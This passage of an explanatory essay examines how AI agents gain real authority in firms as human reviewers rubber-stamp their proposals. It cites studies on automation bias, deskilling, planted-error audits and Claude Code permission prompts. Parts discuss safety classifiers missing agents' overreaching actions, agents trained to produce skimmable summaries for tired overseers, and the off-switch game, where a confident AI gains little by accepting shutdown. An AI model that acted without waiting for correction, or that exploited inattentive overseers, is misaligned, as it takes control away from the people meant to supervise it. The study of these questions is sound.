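The principal's payoff is lowest when the AI succeeds 44% of the time. It is then 0.72, compared with 0.90 without an AI, and it returns to 0.90 only when the AI succeeds 89% of the time. With β = 1, the buyer's payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60 at the 44% success rate, because he works less and is happy with whatever the AI picks. He has no reason to consider how much the company loses when he works less.

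The difference between the last two columns is the principal's gain from letting the AI decide:

(1 − α)E(1 − E)B

This gain is never negative, and it is largest when the AI succeeds half the time. The 2020 paper gives the gain as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B, but that is the gain's derivative with respect to E. Someone who used it as the gain would wrongly give the buyer authority whenever the AI succeeded more than half the time. When β = 1, the buyer puts in the same effort under both arrangements, so the company gets nothing in return for giving him the final say.

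The answer can change when the buyer dislikes the AI's choices. With β = 0.5 and an AI that succeeds 44% of the time, a buyer with authority chooses an effort of 0.78 to avoid falling back on the AI. The principal gets 0.80, compared with 0.72 if the AI decides. Athey and colleagues go further and show that a company might prefer an "antagonistic" AI, whose recommendations suit the buyer so badly that he works hard to avoid them. They also show that it might choose an AI less reliable than the best one available.

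The size of the dip depends on how much the buyer would have found out without the AI. The example assumes that he would always have been informed. If his effort costs him e², as in the earlier worked example, he would have been informed only half the time. The principal's payoff then starts at 0.45 and rises with every improvement in the AI. A mediocre AI can hurt a company most when its people are well informed and well aligned.

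### Recruiters with good and bad AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people try less when they have a better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged from 44 résumés whether each candidate's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers.

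Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to one of three AI tools or to no AI, and told those with a tool how accurate it was. The first 12 résumés were for practice and came with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 résumés, exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, and adjust for differences between recruiters and between candidates.

| | No AI | AI right about 75% of the time | AI right about 85% of the time | AI right over 99% of the time |
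|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Recruiters' accuracy | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per résumé | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Recruiters with the 75% tool spent about ten seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% tool, a statistically significant difference. The evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker. The one-percentage-point gap in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the 75% tool scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but this difference is at the edge of statistical significance.

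In *Human-AI collaboration*, the economist Jason Collins (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson from these figures. The 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% tool did about as well as that tool alone. Collins argued that the recruiters with the 85% tool should have deferred to it more, and that a company should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

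Collins also doubted that the difference in decisions would replicate, though he was more optimistic about the difference in time and effort. The descriptions of the tools differed in wording as well as in percentages. Dell'Acqua told one group that its tool had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that its tool had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, so nobody can tell which of these words or numbers affected the recruiters.

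Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a person who makes the effort always reaches the right decision. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, so extra effort could easily lead them to overrule a correct recommendation. Even with a tool that was almost never wrong, they followed it only 85% of the time and lost about 14 percentage points of accuracy. Collins's point is also consistent with a 2024 review of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Hill, which found that people and AI together do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone, although results vary by task.

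But Collins's advice applies to tasks where everyone has the same goal. The tools and the recruiters had the same goal, and the survey provided a right answer. In the castings example, the head of operations checks partly because the AI may weigh price against delay differently from her. A more accurate forecast of delivery dates would not remove that difference. If she stopped checking because the AI predicted better than she did, she would also stop noticing when it made a trade-off she disagreed with.

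### Following wrong answers

Executives, like freelance recruiters, may accept an AI's word too readily. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chip-maker Nvidia a month ahead. Half could then consult ChatGPT, and the other half discussed the forecast with colleagues. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were worse than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

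Everyone in this study was forecasting the same Nvidia share price, so the ranking of their forecasts depended on a single outcome. If the shares had risen sharply that month, the optimists would have ranked higher. The changes in optimism and confidence are better evidence than the ranking. They suggest that an executive may become more certain after using an AI system without having learned anything that justifies it.

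In laboratory studies, researchers can control whether the AI is right. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who could consult an AI assistant at will and did so on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, compared with having no AI, having the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that people accepted faulty answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time. Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had made mistakes. Paying them for right answers and giving them immediate feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it.

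An uninformed principal with no proposal does nothing, and people protect themselves in a similar way by admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always allowed them to decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI model in the study nearly always got wrong.

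With AI, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in its replication. In the second study, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10% when AI was available, while average confidence rose from about 30 points to 76. When the advice appeared on the screen without people asking for it, they declined only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without the advice.

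Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, with a reminder before each question, those with AI asked it for help less often. They declined 8% of the questions, up from 2%, and answered 16% correctly, up from 11%. But people without AI declined 41% and answered 27% correctly under the same payments.

Some participants may have been delegating sensibly even though the chatbot's advice was usually wrong, because those who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere could reasonably have expected this one to be reliable too. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that people can't have been delegating sensibly when the advice was so often wrong. These participants behaved like the earlier principal who believed that α was 0.95 when it was 0.6, and both need some way of finding out that their belief is wrong.

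*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied how people find out whether an AI assistant is reliable. Participants, who were university students in the first experiment, answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that argued for a particular answer. The assistant was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

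When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned quickly, relying on the helpful assistant 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. People relied on the assistant heavily at first and became cautious only after seeing evidence of mistakes. In another experiment with feedback, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time.

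The head of operations gets much poorer feedback than these students did. If the foundry delivers late, she finds out months after signing, and the delay could have any of several causes. If it delivers on time, she still doesn't know whether one of the other fifty-nine would have been cheaper or better. Her trust in the AI agent could therefore stay high for years even if it is misplaced.

### Loss of skill

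People may also become worse at checking as they do less of it. In the model, a principal who loses her skill has a higher checking cost, k. If k doubles from 2 to 4 and α stays at 0.6, her effort falls from 0.20 to 0.10, so she practises still less, and the right to overrule the AI is worth 0.02 to her instead of 0.04.

The most discussed evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI to help them spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards, according to a summary by Zhou (2025) for the American College of Gastroenterology.

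The study could not show that the AI caused this decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review of the evidence, lists several published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor can expect to find, and the study covered only nineteen doctors. It did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. If the doctors had lost skill, one would expect them to find fewer adenomas per examination and fewer advanced growths, but neither measure fell significantly.

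Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about people who are still learning. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that high-school students with unrestricted AI help in mathematics did better while practising than students who never had it, but worse once it was taken away. A tutoring version that guided students instead of solving the problems largely avoided this harm. In another experiment, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more AI help with logic puzzles when it cost them less, and that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone. However, people chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

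These experiments cover short periods and new skills. They apply more directly to a young buyer who has never compared sixty bids without an AI than to a head of operations with ten years' experience. The young buyer may never learn what a suspicious bid looks like, and the company will eventually need someone to replace the head of operations.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "irony of automation", in which she observed that the more an automated system does, the less its human operators practise and the less they know about its current state, yet they must take over in the rare cases that the system can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same of people who approve AI agents' actions. These people have to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing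 goes wrong, and they gradually become less familiar with the work they are supposed to judge.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent carries out a plan of many steps and asks her to authorise actions along the way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust. Some of the evidence in their position paper is only indirectly about oversight, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI, and some consists of developers' own accounts of how tedious it is to review a coding agent's work. A study that tested the same reviewers before and after a year of approving agents' actions would be more convincing.

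Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could affect an AI trained on users' approval. A tired reviewer may approve a plan because it reads smoothly, and training will then favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. The next version of the agent would then give the head of operations even less reason to check its plans.

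## How to tell who is really deciding

A company's records show who signed each contract, but not who made the decision. Aghion and Tirole thought the key issue in testing their theory was how to measure real authority. They suggested several ways to do it, but admitted that each needed far more careful work than they could give it.

### Overrulings, beneficiaries and courtship

Their simplest suggestion is to count how often the principal overrules the agent. They warn that this count must be corrected for self-censorship, because an agent has no reason to propose a favourite project that he knows will be rejected. If the head of operations dislikes distant foundries, a human buyer will soon stop proposing them. The head of operations will then never overrule the buyer on distant foundries, even though she is the one deciding against them.

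An AI agent trained on its supervisor's past approvals may learn what she wants, or it may learn which kinds of claim she never checks. Her approvals reflect her own control only in the first case, but she could overrule the agent equally often in both.

One can also check whom past decisions benefit. In the castings example, the agent might favour a low invoice price while the head of operations cares more about on-time delivery. Repeated choices of cheap foundries that deliver late would then suggest that the agent is deciding. This works only where their interests differ. When α is close to 1, the same foundry suits both, so the choices don't show who made them.

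Aghion and Tirole also propose finding out who gets courted, since people who want something from an organisation try to please whoever can grant it. If the foundries' sales staff stop taking the head of operations to lunch and start wording their bids to suit the software, they have probably concluded that the software picks the winner, though they could be wrong. Questionnaires are another option, but people who sign without reading may not realise how often they do it, or may not want to admit it.

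### What an approval rate leaves open

Companies can count approvals easily, so the approval rate is the figure they are most likely to have. It reveals little about who decides. Take the special case with two good projects and an AI agent that is always informed. The principal rejects a proposal only if she is informed and prefers the other project, so she approves a share of:

1 − E(1 − α)

| | Congruence, α | Checking effort, E | Proposals she approves | Choices that the AI settles |
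|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer, good agent | 0.95 | 0.8 | 96% | 20% |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor agent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 96% | 90% |
| Alert reviewer, poor agent | 0.6 | 0.8 | 68% | 20% |

The first two reviewers have identical records, but the first judges four proposals in five for herself and the second only one in ten. A low approval rate is more informative. The reviewer in the last row rejects 32% of proposals, so she must have judged at least 32% of them, unless she rejects some at random.

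Judges can also agree with an algorithm's advice without being influenced by it. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of research on AI advice to judges, describes a trial of a risk-assessment tool in which judges followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Many of them might have made the same decisions without it. The review also covers a laboratory study in which people changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. That figure could understate the algorithm's influence, because people who already agreed with the advice had nothing to change.

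### Changing the recommendation but not the facts

A better measure is the chance that the outcome changes when the AI's recommendation changes and the facts stay the same. Suppose the company takes 100 old purchasing decisions and asks buyers who have never seen them to decide again. Everyone gets the same bids, but for each decision half of the buyers get a report that recommends foundry A and half get one that recommends foundry B. If 80% choose A when the report recommends it and 15% choose A when the report recommends B, the recommendation changes the outcome in about 65% of cases. (This assumes that nobody picks a foundry out of spite towards the software.)

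In the model, this measure equals the AI's real authority. If the AI is always informed, its recommendation affects the outcome only when the principal is uninformed, which happens with probability 1 − E.

Planting errors is often easier. The company replaces a few real proposals with ones that any informed person would reject, and counts how many the reviewer catches. In the model, she catches a planted error exactly when she is informed, so the share she catches estimates E, and the share she misses estimates the AI's real authority.

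Besides this estimate, the company needs to know how many sound proposals the reviewer turns down, because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses both numbers to measure how well a person tells good cases from bad ones and, separately, how readily she says yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applied it to two kinds of decision aid, one that recommends an answer and one that gives the user hypotheses to weigh. People performed equally well with both, but recommendations made them more inclined to say yes. Knowledge of the task predicted how well they told the cases apart but did not affect this inclination.

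The kind of error planted also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions of information. Litvak's reviewers were machines, but a person reading a shortlist has a similar problem, because a wrong price appears on the page but nothing there shows that a foundry was left out. A company that plants only wrong prices will not learn whether its buyers would notice a missing foundry. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

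Researchers have begun to test human reviewers of AI work in the same way. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), researchers inserted 36 errors into a research paper written by an AI agent to see whether an auditing tool helped experts find more of them.

### A fault in a child-protection tool

A software fault once had much the same effect as planting errors in decisions about children at risk, which would be unethical to do deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each case from 1 to 20. The tool labelled cases as mandatory investigations if they had the highest risk of the child being removed from home, and staff could drop these only with a supervisor's approval.

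Some of the database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the errors were small. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the correct scores and the ones shown.

Staff investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Changing the recommendation made almost no difference for cases that should have had the label. Staff investigated about the same share of them whatever score appeared on the screen, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

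The tool did affect the staff's decisions. After the county introduced it, staff investigated 71% of these high-risk cases, up from 58%. The fault also did not occur at random, so it provides weaker evidence than an experiment would. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the staff could still use what the caller had told them and open the full records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed.

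### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Programmers who use AI agents approve far more proposals than most managers do, and their software records every click. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs programs for users. By default, it used to ask for permission before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

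These users clearly do not defer to Claude on everything. Misunderstandings are most likely to show up in a plan, while most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the 97% approval rate could come from attentive people with little to object to. That rate also leaves out the many actions that no longer prompt the user. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, which in Aghion and Tirole's terms is closer to delegation than to rubber-stamping.

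Anthropic tested users' attention by planting errors in a coding study. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. An automated classifier, a model that judges whether actions are safe, assessed the same commands.

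| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. They caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier mistakenly let through.

The testers' attention also seems to have faded. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start.

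Real users might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose, or worse, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were meant to be obvious. The most important missing figure is the share of harmless prompts the testers blocked. If they blocked 3%, as ordinary users do, they were between four and five times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a routine one. If they blocked 13.6%, the same share as for dangerous commands, they could not tell the two apart.

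Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with the classifier, and reports in the same article that business customers who use this "auto mode" complete about 25% more code changes. In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, compared with 11% of the planted commands in the later test. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, though the two tests also differed in other ways. In the later article, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

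Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% were graded as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, and some may switch to manual approval because the work is risky.

### Surrender or better-aimed supervision

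A person who stops approving individual actions has not necessarily stopped supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's habits change as they gain experience with Claude Code. Newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session or so, this share had risen to over 40%. Over the same course of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted Claude rose from 5% to about 9%. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the point where Claude stops.)

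Anthropic thinks the two trends reflect a change of strategy, with new users checking each step beforehand and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. A busy principal should do something like this, since under the model her effort is best spent where the stakes and the likely disagreement are greatest. The technology news site The Decoder was more skeptical, reporting the same figures under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

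The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic gives in a footnote. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input whoever is supervising. The software required approval by default, so new users may have approved every step only because they had not yet changed the settings. Users who are asked to approve each step can also refuse it at the prompt instead of interrupting it later.

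Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In Anthropic's sample, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct Claude in about 3% of turns.

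Independent evidence is mixed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. More than half said they watch the agent's output and step in when necessary. They stepped in mostly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to be supervising the direction of the work, which fits how Claude Code's users treat plans and prompts.

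Supervision of the agents' individual actions looked much weaker. Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve at least one of these types without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the finished code does not make up for this weak supervision, because a deleted database or a leaked password may leave no trace in the code.

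Wu and colleagues found that developers who gave agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or take similar precautions. This suggests that experienced users are not aiming their supervision better, since we would then expect those who give agents more freedom to check the remaining requests more closely or use more safeguards. Those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were also more likely to skip close review: 70% often approved something without it, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of one.

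These are self-reported habits from a sample that does not represent developers in general. They still count against the more comforting reading of Anthropic's figures, at least for dangerous actions. An experiment could settle this by planting the same harmful step in sessions that run without prompts and comparing how often new and experienced users stop it in time.

### Override rates and review times in the field

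Outside software, the best-known evidence on human review comes from lawsuits and audits, and it consists mostly of override rates and review times.

The American insurer UnitedHealth has used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient needs after leaving hospital. According to internal documents described in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026), the subsidiary that built the algorithm set a target for 2023 of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of its prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Potter is a critic of the industry, and UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. But if the account is right, a low override rate at this company would not show that staff agreed with the algorithm or had failed to read the files. They could have known that a patient needed another week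 and still have had little real authority over the decision.

The families suing UnitedHealth allege that about 90% of the denials were reversed on appeal, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is two appeals and about two reversals for every 1,000 denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 90% is not the error rate of the algorithm, nH Predict, although people have quoted it that way. The other 998 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. The families sued in November 2023. In March 2026, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*), and the case was still going on that September.

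The evidence about another insurer, Cigna, concerns how long doctors spent on claims. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that company doctors rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told them. A lawsuit alleges that a system called PxDx let doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. Potter also lists this case as unresolved in September 2026.

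Nobody can read a medical file in a second, so if the allegation is true, the doctors contributed only their signatures. A long review is much weaker evidence of who is deciding. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent about as long on a résumé with the near-perfect tool as with none, so review time alone would not have shown whether they were using their own judgement or the tool's.

Two European governments have provided override rates. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner will be attacked again, and officers may raise the score. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. That figure predates VioGén 2, a revised version that Spain introduced in 2025.

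In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile a computer assigned, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

Neither rate alone shows who was deciding. The Polish figure shows that staff judged at least six cases in a thousand for themselves, but they may have judged many more and agreed with the system. The Allegheny County staff declined to investigate about a third of the cases labelled mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. The strongest evidence of their independence comes from the software fault, during which they reached similar decisions even when the score was wrong.

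### How little is known about senior executives

There is much less evidence on the people at the top of organisations. One widely repeated figure is that 69% of senior executives use AI for less than an hour a week. Indig and Johnson (2026), in *Managing the AI mandate upward*, take it from *Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), a US National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that reports surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

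The figure is nearly right. In the surveys, 28% of respondents did not use AI at all in a typical working week and 41% used it for up to an hour, which together make 69%. Another 24% used it for one to five hours and 7% for longer. The average was about 1.5 hours. Yotzov and colleagues themselves emphasise that more than two thirds of executives do use AI, and the same answers support that description equally well. (By coincidence, 69% is also the share of firms in the surveys that use AI.)

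The answers date from November 2025 to January 2026, when AI use was changing fast. In Britain, the share of executives who did not use AI had fallen from 45% to 25% in less than a year.

More importantly, hours of personal use do not measure reliance. A head of operations might never open a chatbot, yet sign only contracts that an AI agent has prepared. Another executive might spend five hours a week using AI to find flaws in her staff's proposals, and thereby gain real authority. A second survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), questioned nearly 750 corporate executives, but it is about AI's effects on productivity and jobs.

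Indig and Johnson also cite a survey by Validity, a software company, in which senior leaders reported about twice as often as junior staff that they had acted on AI recommendations they later suspected were wrong. Leaders may check less, but they may also make more decisions or be quicker to suspect a mistake afterwards. The experiment in which executives forecast Nvidia's share price comes closer to testing their judgement, but it involved a single prediction and the executives had nothing to sign.

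Planted errors would be hard to use at this level because executives make few large decisions. If the head of operations signed twenty major contracts in a year, each with a planted error, and missed them all, her true catch rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

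## When delegation becomes abdication

A company can ask three questions to check whether a principal who still has formal authority has in fact abdicated:

1. Would the principal notice a bad recommendation?
2. If she refused it, would she have a workable alternative?
3. Would correcting it cost less than the harm it does?

A principal's right to refuse does little for her if she cannot spot a bad recommendation, because she will have no occasion to use it. It also does little if she spots the problem but has no alternative, because she will sign a contract she knows to be bad. Deciding whether mistakes are too expensive to correct takes some judgement. Every company lets small ones stand, such as a box of slightly soft pencils, but the right to refuse is of little use when even the largest mistakes are too expensive to correct.

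### One company before and after its buyers left

Suppose AI agents prepare the castings company's contracts and the head of operations signs them. In year one the company still employs six buyers. By year five all six have left, and nobody has replaced them.

| | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Would she notice a bad recommendation? | Often. Buyers who have visited the foundries read many of the proposals, and the factory tells them when castings crack | Rarely. The AI agents also write the reports on how suppliers performed |
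| Has she a workable alternative? | Yes. The buyers know two other foundries, and there are six weeks' castings in stock | No. Proposals arrive the day before the production line would stop |
| What does it cost to replace a bad supplier? | €20,000 | €90,000 |

She signs the same form under the same company rules in both years, so an auditor who checked only her formal authority would find no change.

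Fixing only one of the three answers may not be enough. If the company went back to holding six weeks' stock in year five, she would have time to find another foundry, but nobody on her staff would know where to look.

### What it costs to reverse a decision

In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts first and the principal can later reverse his decision at a cost c. In their example, the principal's gain from reversing a decision is either larger or smaller than c. She reverses the decision when the gain is larger and otherwise lets it stand, even though she would have made a different one. Shareholders are in this position when they can replace a company's directors only through a takeover or a contested vote.

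In the castings company, let the harm from a bad contract be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in units of €100,000, and suppose that replacing the supplier removes all of it. The head of operations should correct a contract only if the harm exceeds c, so the share worth correcting is 1 − c. When c rises from 0.2 to 0.9, this share falls from 80% to 10%. The increase could come about as follows (the figures are invented):

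| Cost of replacing one supplier | Year one | Year five |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation fee | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Finding and vetting another foundry | €4,000 | €35,000 |
| Keeping the production line supplied meanwhile | €6,000 | €45,000 |
| Total, c | €20,000 | €90,000 |

Of the obstacles to switching foundries, only the cancellation fee is written into a contract, and it hasn't changed. Finding another foundry is harder now because the staff who knew whom to call have left. Vetting one requires skill, which people may lose without practice, and records of past prices and test results, which may now exist only in the AI supplier's software.

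The value of being able to reverse a decision falls faster than the share of decisions worth reversing. Averaged over all bad contracts, her gain after paying c is:

(1 − c)²/2

If she notices every bad contract, the right to reverse is worth €32,000 per bad contract in year one but only €500 in year five, because by then the few corrections still worth making barely cover their cost. If she notices 60% of bad contracts in year one and 10% in year five, the right is worth €19,200 and €50 per bad contract, respectively.

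Letting the buyers go may still have been sensible. Suppose they cost €400,000 a year. With ten bad contracts a year, the company gives up corrections worth about €190,000, so it saves money overall. It would break even at about 21 bad contracts a year. But the company has also lost its means of counting them. In year one, the head of operations noticed six of the ten bad contracts. If there are thirty in year five and she notices three, she will think purchasing has improved.

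A high c would encourage a human agent's initiative. An AI agent that is always informed needs no such encouragement, so a high c is a loss to the principal unless it saves money elsewhere, as it did here with salaries. Aghion and Tirole add that c need not be entirely wasted, since part of it may be a payment to somebody, such as a dismissed manager's severance package. If the purchasing software's supplier charges for handing over the company's own records, the supplier earns part of c and has a reason to keep it high.

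### Recalling a loan

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, doubt that a boss can transfer a decision right to a subordinate who stays inside the firm. She can overturn his decision even if she has promised not to, and no court will stop her. In their phrase, decision rights inside firms are loaned, not owned. The owners would have to sell the business unit to transfer one permanently.

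Such a loan of authority lasts because the boss would lose out by breaking her promise. Suppose overruling a buyer would gain her €30,000 today, but he would then put in less effort, costing her €5,000 a month. Ignoring interest, she does better to let his decision stand if she expects to work with him for more than six months.

An AI agent whose effort does not depend on who decides cannot punish her in this way. In that respect she could recall a decision right from software more easily than from any employee, by withdrawing its access to the ordering system. She would immediately regain the right to choose foundries, but not the ability to choose them well. For that she would need somebody who can do the work, records that this person can read, foundries willing to deal with a newcomer, and enough stock to last until the first order arrives. She would also need a reason to take the decision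 back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that what a boss knows affects how strongly she is tempted to break her promise. The head of operations in year five feels no temptation because she sees nothing to object to. An observer could easily mistake this for trust.

She can also take back only part of the authority she delegated. If the company kept one buyer who handled a tenth of the castings contracts without the agents, she could take back the rest more easily than if she started from nothing.

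### Whether an AI would let itself be overruled

All of this assumes that the AI stops when she tells it to. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI has a reason to let a human switch it off. The AI in their model aims to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it proceed or switch it off.

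Suppose the AI estimates that a contract has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Signing it at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 if she knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, because she allows the good contract and stops the bad one. The AI gains by leaving her able to switch it off because it learns from her refusal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is perfectly rational, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad for her.

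But people make mistakes, and a confident AI has less reason to accept them. The next table uses a simplified case in which the human makes the wrong choice equally often with good and bad contracts.

| AI's confidence that the contract is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if she makes no mistakes | Waiting is better if she is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% of the time |
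| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% of the time |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. The car has enough information about what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is not fully rational, an AI will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain.

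Rubber-stamping also removes the AI's reason to wait for approval, but in a different way. If the head of operations approves everything, her signature gives the AI no information, and waiting leads to the same result as acting at once.

Designers could make an AI more willing to accept correction by making it less sure of itself. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. Excess uncertainty would therefore make a purchasing agent lose more usefulness if it had sixty foundries to consider than if it had two.

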